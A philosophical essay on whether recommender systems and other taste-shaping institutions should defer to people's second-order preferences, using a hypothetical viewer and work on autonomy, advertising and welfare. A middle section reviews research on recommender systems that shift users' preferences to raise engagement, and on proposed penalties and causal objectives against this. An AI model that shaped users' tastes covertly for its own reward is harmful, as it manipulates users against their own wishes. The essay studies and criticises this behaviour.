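# Should a system that shapes people's tastes defer to their preferences about being shaped?

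## What is a preference about how one's tastes are shaped?

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone who wishes she enjoyed exercise has one, and so does a smoker who would like to stop craving cigarettes. Philosophers and economists study such preferences partly because some institutions change what people want. These include schools, broadcasters, advertisers, public-health agencies and recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or song for each user of a website. None of them can fully justify its choices by saying that it gives people what they want, since what people want depends partly on those choices. One proposal is that such institutions should instead consider what people want to want, and how people want others to influence them. Some critics doubt that second-order preferences carry any special authority. Others point out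 that an institution can change them just as it changes tastes, and political philosophers ask whether a state may let a majority's idea of a good life guide what everybody learns to like.

Ana is a hypothetical viewer who watches quarrel clips, short recordings of strangers shouting at each other, on a video service every night. She enjoys them more than anything else the service offers, but she wishes she liked long documentaries, which she usually abandons after ten minutes. She also dislikes it when the service steers her without telling her, and would object even if it were steering her towards documentaries.

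Ana's preference for quarrel clips over documentaries is a taste, or first-order preference, which means a preference for one thing over another. Her wish to like documentaries and her objection to hidden steering are both second-order preferences. The video service is a shaper, meaning any institution or technology whose choices predictably change what people want. It is a shaper even if its managers don't intend to change Ana's tastes and only want her to keep watching. Deference means letting a person's second-order preferences decide how the shaper acts. The service would not be deferring to Ana if it surveyed her about her wishes, used the answers to help forecast her viewing, and then did whatever kept her online longest.

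### Wanting a desire, and wanting it to win

The usual starting point is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt calls desires to do or not to do something first-order, and adds that people also want to have certain desires, or to be without them. He then notes that "she wants to want it" can describe two different situations.

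Suppose a doctor who treats people addicted to narcotics thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to have a real desire for the drug, one that would incline him to some degree to take it, but he does not want to take it. He may even make sure that he can't, in case the craving comes. Taking the drug would not satisfy his wish, which is only to feel the craving.

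Most people who want to want something also want that desire to move them to act. Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, as opposed to desires that merely pull at her, and he defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be one's will. His example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man already has this desire, among others, and wants it to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt thinks nobody can coherently want a desire to be her will unless she already has it. The doctor, however, can want to feel a craving without already having one.

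Ana's wish could be of either sort. If she already has some desire to watch documentaries and wants it to prevail over her desire to watch clips at eleven at night, she has a second-order volition. If documentaries do not interest her, she wants a desire she does not have yet. A service trying to help would have to create that taste, whereas in the first case it could strengthen an existing one. She might even resemble the doctor. If she were a trainee television producer, for example, she could want to feel what documentary lovers feel without wanting to spend her evenings watching documentaries. A service that treated "I wish I liked documentaries" as a request for a new viewing schedule would then give her something she did not want.

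Frankfurt's best-known cases are two drug addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom give in every time. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to move him. The other addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent with no second-order volitions. He may feel the same conflict between craving and aversion, and may reason carefully about how to get the drug, but he never asks himself whether he wants the craving to move him. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons, and thinks that adults also act wantonly, with varying frequency.

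Suppose Ana has a neighbour who watches the same clips for the same number of hours but has never wondered whether he is glad to like them. Their viewing histories could be identical, but a service could defer only to Ana's preference on this subject, because her neighbour has none. Deference therefore can't be a complete policy for any service with users like him, and presumably every large service has many.

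Frankfurt did not restrict what second-order volitions may be about or how people form them, so they need not be moral and may even be capricious. A new employee could wish she liked quarrel clips because her colleagues often talk about them at lunch, and her wish would be a second-order preference just as Ana's is. By this definition, a second-order preference need not be a preference for better taste. The definition also leaves open whether such a preference has any authority over a taste, which Watson doubted in his introduction to the volume, and whether it would need a still higher preference behind it to have that authority.

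### Present tastes, later tastes and the process of change

Second-order preferences also differ in what they are about. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use "meta-preference" for what is here a second-order preference, and they sort the simplest cases into a two-by-two table. One side of the table has what a person likes or dislikes, and the other has whether she likes or dislikes that fact about herself. Here are their four labels, with entries for Ana:

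| | Ana likes the thing | Ana dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **She is glad of her taste** | Righteous pleasure: radio plays | Righteous hatred: gambling streams |
| **She wishes her taste were different** | Guilty pleasure: quarrel clips | Guilty hatred: long documentaries |

The table covers tastes a person has now. Ashton and Franklin treat preferences about one's later tastes separately, calling them "conative preferences". One of the two gives an example from his own life. He dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. They concede that the difference between this and a guilty hatred seems slight, but observe that someone with a guilty pleasure need not want to lose it. Ana might wince at her fondness for quarrel clips and still want to keep it as her one bad habit. A service that treated every sign of embarrassment as a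 request for change would misread her.

A person may also have preferences about how her preferences come about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, introduce the term "preference-change preferences" for these, which this report shortens to "process preferences". For example, someone may welcome changes to her tastes through teaching, argument and practice but reject hidden repetition. Franklin and colleagues hold that a person's approval of the resulting taste does not settle whether the change was acceptable. They draw on Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with a person's autonomy because she is unaware of the process and so cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference.

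The service could satisfy either of Ana's two wishes without satisfying the other. Suppose it slips two-minute documentary excerpts between her quarrel clips and lengthens them over a year without telling her. Ana ends up loving documentaries, as she wanted, but through a method she objected to. Or suppose the service tells her it will make quarrel clips harder to resist, explains the method, and goes ahead. It has hidden nothing from her, but she is further than before from the taste she hoped for. To know what Ana would accept, a shaper therefore needs to know both what she wants to like and her views on method.

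### Rankings of rankings

Economists usually write a taste as a ranking of outcomes. Let Q stand for an evening of quarrel clips and D for an evening of documentaries, and let ≻₁ mean "preferred to" at the first level. Ana's ranking of outcomes is

Q ≻₁ D.

Her second-order preference ranks the possible rankings, with ≻₂ for "preferred to" at the second level:

(D ≻₁ Q) ≻₂ (Q ≻₁ D).

In words, she would rather prefer documentaries to clips than prefer clips to documentaries. The two lines don't contradict each other, because they rank different things.

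Richard Jeffrey worked out an early version of this in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). He treated preference as a relation between sentences. "Ana prefers documentaries to clips" is itself a sentence, so it can stand on either side of another "prefers", and this step can be repeated to form preferences at higher levels. The approach can also express process preferences. For example, Ana can rank "Ana comes to prefer documentaries because the service openly encouraged her" above or below "Ana comes to prefer documentaries because the service secretly trained her".

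The economist Amartya Sen wanted rankings of rankings for a different purpose. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, criticised economic theory's picture of human behaviour, including the way it relies on a single preference ordering to describe a person. John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one ethical and one subjective. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen considered this an advance but objected that it gives no basis for choosing when the two conflict. He ranked the orderings themselves to express the missing moral judgement. Ana's case is not obviously a moral one, but describing it requires the same structure. If we knew only that she had one ranking with clips on top and another with documentaries on top, we could not tell which she would rather live by.

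The notation makes second-order preferences look more complete than they can be. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) points out that a list of n options allows n! strict rankings. That makes two rankings for Ana's pair of options, six for three kinds of programme and more than 3.6 million for ten. Nobody has a considered view about which of 3.6 million sets of tastes she would most like to have. People have only partial preferences, such as "more documentaries, fewer quarrels", and a shaper that defers has to work from those.

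Ji also gives a formal model, in which "preferring a preference" means preferring to behave as if one held it. The model ranks acts of choosing. Each act is a pair (x, A), where x is the option someone picks and A is the menu she picks it from. At first Ji supposes that she cares only about these acts and not about the outcomes. Given a set of axioms, the value of an act is then

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

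Here v scores options by the ranking the person thinks she should ideally have, and r(A) is an option on the same menu against which her choice is judged.

Suppose documentaries score 1, quarrel clips score 0, and the value of a choice is its score minus that of the reference point. If the service removes the clips, documentaries are their own reference point, and choosing them is worth 1 − 1 = 0. Ana has given nothing up, so her choice expresses no preference. If both are available and the reference point is the worst option, choosing documentaries is worth 1 and choosing clips is worth 0, so Ana does best when the clips are there and she turns them down. If the reference point is the best option, choosing documentaries is worth 0 and choosing clips is worth −1, so she gains nothing from having the clips available and loses if she chooses them. Two viewers who agree on which taste is ideal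 can therefore disagree about whether the service should keep the clips.

Ji's definition leaves out part of what Ana means. He separates preferences over someone's preferences from preferences over what that person desires. A wife may be upset that the dishes are undone, that her husband chose not to do them, or that he would do them willingly but dislike every minute. The retitled version of the paper, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026), opens with such a wife, who has not told her husband to wash up because, she says, he should want to do it. Ana could keep a resolution to choose documentaries every night while still craving a good quarrel, and Ji's model would count her as having the preference she prefers to have. But she said she wished she *liked* documentaries, so she probably wants the craving to go as well.

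### Evidence, veto and instruction

A shaper that knows Ana's second-order preferences still has to decide how much weight to give them, and in which decisions. *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011) holds that such preferences have no role in judging actions aimed at ordinary ends, and matter only where an action changes or maintains someone's first-order preferences. On this view, Ana's wish to like documentaries gives her no reason to watch one tonight unless watching it would help her acquire the taste. The restriction excludes less of what a shaper does than it may seem to, because a recommendation that entertains Ana tonight may also make her a little fonder of whatever it recommends. To that extent, her second-order preferences bear on the recommendation.

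In the weakest version, the service treats Ana's wish as evidence of what would be good for her, or of what she would later be glad about, and considers it alongside other evidence such as her viewing and ratings. This is not strictly deference, because the wish is only one input to the decision. Franklin and colleagues also stop short of deference, though they seem to give second-order preferences weight in their own right. They write that second-order preferences must be balanced against ordinary ones, and that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strongly held taste.

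A veto gives Ana more control, because the service may not change her tastes in ways she objects to, whatever its other evidence suggests. Ashton and Franklin make a similar suggestion, that a recommender system could ask a user, before serving an item, whether she is comfortable with how it would affect her preferences. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content, though not about how the film will affect them. The proposal requires a system that can predict such effects, and Ana would soon tire of answering a question before every clip. Standing refusals would be more practical. She could tell the service once not to steer her without telling her, and not to show her anything that deepens her taste for quarrels. Neither refusal would require the service to do anything about documentaries.

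The strongest form is a positive instruction, which requires the service to help bring about the change Ana wants. Ashton and Franklin lend this some support when they say that a system also does something bad if it denies people the future tastes they want, since it may trap them in a state they would like to leave. Given such an instruction, the service might offer Ana short documentaries about the kinds of dispute she already enjoys watching, and tell her why it is showing them. This demands much more of the service than a veto does, because it has to know how to produce the taste as well as whether she would welcome it, and it has to spend effort on her project. A friend who never manipulates Ana treats her decently, and it is not obvious that he wrongs her if he doesn't also get her to love documentaries.

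Ana would probably want to be able to both veto and instruct, because her preference about the process works naturally as a veto and her wish for a new taste as an instruction. An instruction alone would permit the year of hidden excerpts.

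## Could a system leave people's tastes alone?

Ana's video service might try to avoid the question by no longer trying to change people's tastes. Each user would keep the tastes she has, so the service wouldn't need to find out what Ana wants to want, and nobody could accuse it of substituting its judgement for hers.

Governments, at least, cannot leave people's tastes alone, according to Kniess (2024) in *Shaping people's preferences*, an article about whether a liberal state may discourage smoking. Kniess starts from the sociological commonplace that people form their preferences against a background of laws, norms and institutions, and points out that governments set much of this background. Laws settle who owns what, and people tend to value a thing more once they have it (the endowment effect). Laws also influence social norms, which make unusual preferences harder to act on. Kniess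 cites research that attributes part of the decline in hostility towards gay and lesbian people to the legalisation of same-sex marriage. A government that refused to legalise it would have influenced attitudes too, because a country has to have some marriage law. Similarly, its rules must make guns either easy or hard to buy. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so Kniess concludes that a government has no duty to leave tastes unaffected. It can still be neutral in its aims and in the reasons it gives.

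The endowment effect is a problem even for a government that only wants to follow people's existing preferences. Suppose a factory's smoke drifts over a woman's garden, and being free to pollute is worth 200 a month to the factory. If the law allows the smoke, she would pay at most 100 a month to stop it. If the law gives her a right to clean air, she would want at least 300 a month to give it up. The smoke therefore continues under the first law and stops under the second, and each outcome fits what the two parties want.

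A well-known theorem by the economist Ronald Coase implies that if bargaining costs nothing, two sides bargaining over a right should reach the same result whoever holds it at the start. Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, objects that the theorem treats preferences as fixed, when granting someone a right can change how much she values it. Any legal system has to give the right to somebody, and Sunstein sees no way to identify the preferences people would have if there were no law.

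A video service has to put something at the top of the screen, even though it is not a government and no law obliges it to recommend anything. If it lists videos by date, users will mostly see whoever posts most often. If it offers only a search box, Ana will find what she already knows to look for, and she is unlikely to discover a taste for films about glaciers. Even if the service closed down, she would presumably spend her evenings with something else that shaped her tastes. So Kniess's argument seems to apply to companies too. But a service that can't avoid affecting people's tastes still isn't free to affect them however it likes.

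### Leaving it to the market

Kniess considers a critic who accepts all this and wants the government to do as little as possible, defining basic rights and then leaving people's tastes to families, civil society and, above all, the market. He replies that this "laissez-faire" view is one more way of shaping tastes, and that its supporters have to defend it like any other. He quotes John Rawls, who wrote in 1971 that an economic system is also "a way of creating and fashioning wants in the future". Rawls inferred that choosing between economic systems involves some view of what is good for human beings.

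Staying out is not easy to defend, because a government that does so may leave others to shape people's tastes. The tobacco industry, which pioneered much of modern marketing, associated cigarettes with daring for boys and empowerment for girls. Liberals who want the state to keep its distance usually care about people's independence, which the industry did little to protect. Kniess also mentions tastes that people form because their options were unfairly narrow, as when someone dismisses an education she never had the chance to try. He allows that leaving markets and families to themselves may for the most part be the most justifiable policy, but he insists that it needs a justification. His own standard for one appeals to goods such as health that are useful for almost any plan of life.

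Economists had argued about the market's part in this long before. The usual case for producing more goods was that people wanted them. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, replied that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, passively when people see what their neighbours have bought and actively through advertising. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. If the demons simply arrive, we should applaud his efforts to find the shirts. If he has been breeding them himself, he might consider breeding fewer. Galbraith also drew the stronger conclusion that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, since nobody needs an advertisement to tell him that he is hungry.

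Friedrich Hayek answered him in a 1961 essay, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (DiLorenzo, 2025). Hayek agreed that people learn nearly all their wants from others, and thought that the innate ones probably stop at food, shelter and sex. But he argued that if wants were unimportant because they are learned, all of human culture would be unimportant too. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and Hayek had learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others. Schools try to give children a taste for literature, and nobody thinks this makes literature worthless.

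Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not settle how much it matters. But Galbraith also made a claim about evidence, and the example of literature does not refute it. Suppose the service could train Ana over a year to love either quarrel clips or documentaries, and that she would end up rating her evenings nine out of ten either way. If the managers choose quarrel clips, they cannot cite her ratings as evidence that they chose well, because she would have given the same ratings if they had chosen documentaries.

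The ratings do matter. Once Ana has the taste, an evening that satisfies it is probably better for her than one that frustrates it. If one taste led to ratings of nine and the other to ratings of four, that would also be a reason to prefer the first. But a service that went only by ratings would have a reason to give people whatever tastes are easiest to satisfy, and could get high ratings by teaching them to want little. A literature teacher can point out that her pupils enjoy the books she taught them to enjoy, but she can also explain what is good about the books.

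Hayek also argued that no single producer determines what people want. Each is one influence among many, and customers still choose among the producers' offers. Even if each customer heard from only one producer, Hayek thought, the example of other customers would soon outweigh that producer's pressure. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could deliberately determine people's wants.

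Ana's service can't do that either, since she has friends and can stop watching. But it picks each video for her based on how she responded to the last one, which gives it more control than a soap manufacturer had in 1961. It may also choose which comments she sees and which videos appear popular, in which case it partly controls how other people influence her. Hayek's reassurance therefore gets weaker as one shaper controls more of what a person sees.

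### Clicks and welfare

Engineers usually judge a recommender system by how well it predicts what people do, using measures such as the share of displayed items that users click. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says such measures treat behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction. The paper also cites an argument by Wagner and colleagues that feedback loops make standard measures "performative", meaning that using a measure changes what it measures. If the service promotes what Ana clicked yesterday and this makes her like it more, her clicks today will seem to confirm that the service identified her tastes correctly.

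Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, attack the usual moral defence of these systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers commonly describe recommender systems as estimating users' preferences and using the estimates to recommend good items.
2. This description carries a moral justification with it, that the systems do good by making people better off, and make them better off by satisfying their preferences.
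3. To support that justification, researchers need a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, including which preferences matter for welfare.
4. Most of them have no explicit account of this kind. They gesture instead at old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted.
5. Several connected problems make it doubtful whether the systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

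Khosrowi and Beck conclude that the justification is defective as it stands. Ana, for example, may have clicked on a quarrel clip because she preferred it, or because it was at the top of the screen and she was tired. Even if she preferred it, someone still has to explain why getting it made her better off.

A defender would probably dispute the third step. Cooks feed people well without a theory of nutrition, so perhaps engineers can do people good without a theory of welfare. The comparison works only if the engineers have a way to notice when things go wrong. A cook sees people leave the table hungry or fall ill. A company that looks only at clicks has no such check, and it can't use them to find out whether they are a good guide to people's welfare.

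Khosrowi and Beck do not think the problem is hopeless, and they sketch a research programme to supply the missing theory. That theory would have to deal with tastes that the system produced. One option is to leave those tastes out of the calculation, but then somebody has to work out what Ana's tastes would have been without the system.

### Three attempts to define "no influence"

Computer scientists had already tried something like this in 2021 and 2022. They worried that a system trained to keep people engaged could do so better by changing them, for instance by making them easier to predict.

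Ashton and Franklin report that Everitt and colleagues (2021) considered a recommender that chooses content to suit a counterfactual user, such as an Ana who has never used the service. They showed that this system has no incentive to manipulate tastes. Nothing it does to the real Ana can improve its results, because it is choosing for someone it cannot affect.

The approach works only if there is a fact about what this other Ana likes and someone can estimate it. Television and rival services would still have influenced her over the same years. If the real Ana had used the service since she was six, the estimate would be little better than a guess, much like an estimate of what people would want without any law. The approach would also have an odd result in practice. If using the service led the real Ana to love documentaries, the service would keep choosing videos for her as if she had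 never come to love them.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalised a system for shifting people's preferences in unnatural ways. They counted a shift as natural if a random slate of recommendations would have caused it. They then compared systems trained with and without the penalty in a simulation, and scored the recommendations in three ways. These are the results when training and scoring both used the simulated users' true preferences:

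| Tastes used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has after using that system | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have after random slates | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system without the penalty scores higher only if we judge each system by the tastes people have after using it. Judged by the users' original tastes, its recommendations are worth about zero. The direction of the result was the same in all four combinations of training and scoring that Carroll and colleagues reported. These results are a quantified example of Galbraith's problem. The users were simulated, so the results show how a satisfaction score can mislead, but not how often it does so on real services.

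Treating the random slate as natural assumes that random selection is neutral. If the catalogue has nine quarrel clips for every documentary, a random slate will be mostly quarrels, and a growing fondness for quarrels will count as natural. Whoever fills the catalogue therefore has a large influence on how the system may change people's tastes. Ashton and Franklin found the reasoning behind the penalty promising but this implementation inadequate.

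Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to stop a system from changing users' tastes as a means to its goal. They class users' preferences as "delicate" because it is hard to specify which preferences a system should aim for and because preferences are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Their method requires a diagram of the causal paths by which the system's actions can affect its reward. They then train the system to maximise only the effects that do not pass through users' preferences. They would rather a system had no incentive to manipulate preferences than an incentive to encourage the "right" ones.

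Suppose a quarrel clip would keep Ana watching for ten minutes tonight and, by deepening her taste for quarrels, add sixty minutes over the next month. A music video would keep her watching for twelve minutes tonight and add nothing later. A system that maximises total viewing picks the quarrel clip, because seventy minutes is more than twelve. A system trained by the method of Farquhar and colleagues ignores the sixty minutes that would come from changing her taste, so it compares ten minutes with twelve and picks the music video.

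But suppose the music video would hold her for only eight minutes. The second system now picks the quarrel clip as well, and Ana's taste for quarrels deepens as much as it would have under the first. The method removes a reason for changing her taste but does not prevent the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work on random slates, contains a similar warning that short-sighted systems, which optimise only for the immediate response, can also cause systematic and undesirable shifts in people's preferences. The method also relies on designers to draw the diagram correctly, which is difficult when tonight's ten minutes already depend on a taste that last month's clips helped to create.

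Ashton and Franklin object to all three proposals because people welcome some changes to their tastes. Ana wants to become someone who likes documentaries. If the service helped her, the penalty for unnatural shifts could apply just as it would if the service had hooked her on gambling streams. Under the method of Farquhar and colleagues, she might still acquire the taste, but only by luck, because the service could not try to bring it about. Ashton and Franklin conclude that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that the system has to learn which tastes people want to have.

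This criticism seems right if the rules are meant as ideals, but they are easier to defend as precautions. A rule that keeps out both tutors and con men may be worth having while nobody can reliably tell them apart, and a company that profits from Ana's viewing is not the best judge of which changes she would welcome. The proposals do not seem to have given the field an agreed standard. In 2026, Khosrowi and Beck still found that most recommender research had no coherent theory of which preferences matter for welfare.

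### Side effects

Someone who wants the service to leave tastes alone could accept that it will affect them, and ask only that it not do so on purpose. A long tradition in ethics, known as the doctrine of double effect, treats intended harms differently from merely foreseen ones. The standard example is a doctor who gives a dying patient enough morphine to stop the pain, knowing that it may shorten his life. Many people think she may do this, but may not give the same dose in order to kill him. Similarly, entertaining Ana while foreseeing that she will grow fonder of quarrels may be less objectionable than setting out to make her fonder of them.

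This point has some merit. Someone who intends to change Ana's taste will try another method if one fails, and he will be pleased when her resolve gives way. A side effect doesn't adjust to her resistance, so she can escape it more easily.

But the doctrine has never excused every foreseen but unintended harm. The doctor needs a serious reason, and she should not use morphine if a safer drug would work as well. By the same standard, the service has to explain why Ana's amusement justifies the change in her tastes, and whether it could amuse her some other way. So a hands-off policy needs a defence even if the service does not intend to change her tastes. Kniess similarly argues that governments have to justify their role, whether it is active or passive.

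Intentions are also hard to separate from side effects in a company that learns from results. Suppose the engineers test two versions of the service, and the managers keep the second because its users come back more often. At this point, nobody intends to change users' tastes. Then an analyst tells the managers that users come back more often because the second version makes them fonder of quarrels, and the managers still keep it for the extra visits. From then on, they knowingly make money partly by changing people's tastes. They could have avoided knowing this by never asking the analyst to look, but choosing not to know would be a poor excuse for keeping the second version.

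The hands-off view still supports a good deal of restraint. A shaper should not set out to change people's tastes for its own profit, and when it foresees that it will change them anyway, it should have a reason it could give to the people affected. Kniess holds that if a shaper does intervene, respect for autonomous adults requires it to use the least intrusive and most transparent means, other things being equal. Hayek's argument is also a reason to want several competing shapers, so that no one of them controls most of what a person sees.

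Restraint matters most for people like Ana's neighbour, who has no second-order preference about quarrel clips for the service to follow. It is not enough for Ana, because a restrained service could still strengthen her taste for quarrels every night without trying to, and it would do nothing about the documentaries.

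## Why should what people want to want settle the matter?

If the video service can't avoid changing Ana's tastes, it could ask her which tastes she would like to have. It would be strange to ignore her answer, but deferring to her means going further and letting her answer decide. The three main arguments for deferring appeal to her autonomy, her welfare and the respect the service owes her.

### Tastes of one's own

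Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Advertising*, defines autonomy as a person's capacity to govern herself, by making choices based on her own beliefs and desires. It is hard to say which desires are her own, since she learned most of them from other people. Gerald Dworkin, who like Frankfurt relied on higher-order desires, thought that her attitude to a desire matters more than its origin. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as a capacity to reflect on one's first-order desires, and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order preferences and values. This suggests an argument for deference:

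1. A shaper should not undermine people's autonomy.
2. It undermines a person's autonomy if it gives her tastes that are not her own.
3. A taste is her own if she endorses it on reflection, and is not her own if she rejects it on reflection.
4. Her second-order preferences show which tastes she endorses and which she rejects.
5. So her second-order preferences should decide which tastes a shaper gives her.

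Advertising is a good test of the third step, because advertisers set out to create desires and their audience seldom asked them to. Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, imagined seeing a television commercial for Grecian Formula 16, a hair dye, and suddenly wanting to be young again. He agreed with Hayek that a desire can be someone's own even if the surrounding culture produced it, and he saw no reason to treat desires produced by commercials differently. In his view, a desire is a person's own if she wants to keep it and fulfil it, and foreign if she disowns it, as a kleptomaniac does when he seeks treatment for his urge to steal.

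Arrington thought that most desires created by advertising pass this test. His main evidence was that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". When he stopped buying something, the desire had usually just faded. He allowed for exceptions, including his own desire for a heavily advertised steak sauce. He took the same view of desires created by subliminal advertisements, which work without the audience consciously noticing them.

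Repeat purchases are poor evidence that people endorse their tastes. Frankfurt's unwilling addict keeps taking the drug although he hates his addiction. Ana's neighbour watches clips of people quarrelling every night without regret, but only because he has never asked himself whether he is glad to like them. If a lack of regret were enough to make a taste autonomous, people who never reflect would have the most autonomous tastes.

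Crisp's *Persuasive Advertising, Autonomy, and the Creation of Desire* answered Arrington in 1987. Vaidya's textbook chapter *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer* reprints both papers. Crisp pointed out that repeat purchases might only show how well the advertising had worked. His main objection was that a person can accept a desire even though the advertiser bypassed her reasons in creating it. Suppose a commercial shows a man using hair dye, and then shows him in a position of authority, surrounded by admirers. A viewer buys the dye and says he wants to look young, but he actually buys it because the commercial has linked it with his unconscious desires for power and sex. He could not accept that link as a good reason for buying it, so Crisp concludes that he never really decided to buy it.

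Crisp gave a simpler example in *A World without Advertising?* (2012), a post on the Practical Ethics blog. Scent, price and healing properties are reasons for preferring one aftershave to another. Having seen the bottle advertised alongside a surfer is not a reason, although it may well be why a man buys it.

The two philosophers also disagreed about control. Arrington held that one person controls another only if he intends her to act in a certain way, his intention brings the act about, and he intends to ensure that all the necessary conditions for it hold. By this standard advertisers merely influence people, because they rely on desires for youth or adventure that their customers already have. Crisp replied by imagining an evil genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig by connecting dancing with his existing desire for power. The genius did not create that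 desire, but he plainly controls the man. Crisp proposed that one person controls another when he causes her to act for reasons she could not accept as good ones. A student can learn that her teachers caused her beliefs and still think them true, but a victim of brainwashing could not accept the explanation of her beliefs and go on holding them.

Crisp's account fits Ana's service better than Arrington's does. The service detected an interest she already had in other people's conflicts and built on it. Arrington would have to call that mere influence, however thoroughly the service arranged the rest of her evening.

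Crisp's best-known example is a cinema in New Jersey that reportedly sold far more ice cream after flashing advertisements too briefly for anyone to notice. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, points out that every attempt to replicate the result has failed, and cites researchers who call the original study a hoax. How often advertisers succeed in bypassing people's reasons is therefore an open question. But the objection to Arrington does not depend on this result, because it requires only that someone could endorse a desire and still be appalled to learn how she came by it.

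A defender of deference can accept most of what Crisp says. Arrington asked only whether the customer endorses wanting the dye. Crisp noted that many people also have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, which is a process preference. A service that defers to Ana has to follow her process preferences too, so it could not excuse a year of hidden documentary excerpts by pointing out that she now loves documentaries.

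The reply works less well for people who say they don't mind manipulation. Crisp suggests that they may lack a desire they ought to have, and that this may be evidence of profound manipulation. He may be right about some of them, but a system that acted on his suggestion would be following its own opinion about which second-order preferences people should have.

Some people seem to have good reasons not to mind how their desires are changed. Aylsworth imagines Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and goes to a hypnotist. She sincerely doesn't care how he does it. If he succeeds by exploiting an unconscious fear, he has bypassed her reasons, but it would be odd to accuse him of violating her autonomy. Aylsworth prefers a test that John Christman proposed in 1991. Under this test, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist the way it developed when she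 attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Aylsworth also applies the test to Ricardo, who tells a news site that he would like to see a wide range of views but keeps reading the same few partisan outlets. The site then shows him advertisements that subtly suggest reading more widely would make him sexier. He starts to do so, and believes he simply enjoys the articles. Aylsworth argues that Ricardo might accept this process on reflection, but grants that he might also find it repugnant. The site's operators don't know which reaction he would have. Samantha agreed to the method, whereas Ricardo only stated a goal, and the operators have a financial interest in guessing that he would approve of the method too.

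Even when it includes process preferences, the autonomy argument mainly supports a veto. To show that the service should also help Ana love documentaries, one would have to claim that it has a duty to promote her autonomy, as well as not to undermine it.

### An addiction with a free supply

Perhaps the service should help because Ana would be better off. Many economists, and some philosophers, think that a person is better off when she gets what she wants. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) challenges the simplest version of this view with a thought experiment. Someone offers to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, though it would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour. You won't have to wait, because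 he will give you an ample supply. The injections cause no pleasure or pain, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

Suppose we measure a person's welfare by adding up their satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtracting the frustrated ones. If each morning's craving has a strength of 10 and is always satisfied, the addiction adds 3,650 points a year and subtracts nothing. If a long-awaited visit to an old friend is worth 500 points, the addiction does you more good each year, by this measure, than seven such visits. Parfit expected that most people would not welcome the offer, and it is hard to see what good the injections would do them.

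The trouble seems to be that almost nobody wants to have the craving. It can't just be that somebody else caused the desire, since Hayek acquired his taste for Jane Austen from other people, and reading her presumably did him some good. Parfit suggested counting only what he called global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Most people would rather live without an addiction than with one, even if the supply never failed. This global preference is close to a second-order preference, although it concerns a way of living and not only a desire.

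In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis used second-order desires to explain value in general. He proposed that something is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, he thought, is to desire to desire it. On this view, an addict who desires his high but hates himself for it does not value it. Conditions are ideal when we have full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, which roughly means having imagined it as thoroughly and vividly as possible.

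A defender of deference could use this account as follows:

1. Other things being equal, a shaper should give people tastes whose satisfaction would be good for them.
2. What is good for a person is what she would desire to desire if she had full imaginative acquaintance with it.
3. Her actual second-order preferences show what she would then desire to desire.
4. So her actual second-order preferences should decide which tastes a shaper gives her.

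Lewis's account supports the second step imperfectly, because he was defining value, not welfare. Someone can value the survival of a language she will never hear, and it may survive without making her any better off. This difference matters less for Ana's evenings, which mostly affect Ana. A larger problem is that what she wants to want now may differ from what she would want to want under ideal conditions. Ana usually abandons long documentaries after ten minutes. She can picture the sort of person who loves them, but she may have little idea what it would be like to spend an evening absorbed in one. Lewis's definition doesn't imply that a wish based on so little acquaintance is a wish for something valuable.

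She knows much more about quarrel clips because she has watched them every night, and she can probably remember her evenings before she started. If she also wanted to lose her taste for them, Lewis's account would support that wish better than it supports her wish to love documentaries.

A defender can reply that actual preferences, however imperfect, are the best evidence anyone has. Nobody can place Ana in ideal conditions, and the managers know even less than she does about what such an evening would be like for her. The service could also easily give her more experience to judge from. If she agrees, it could pick one very good documentary for her to watch to the end, and then ask her again.

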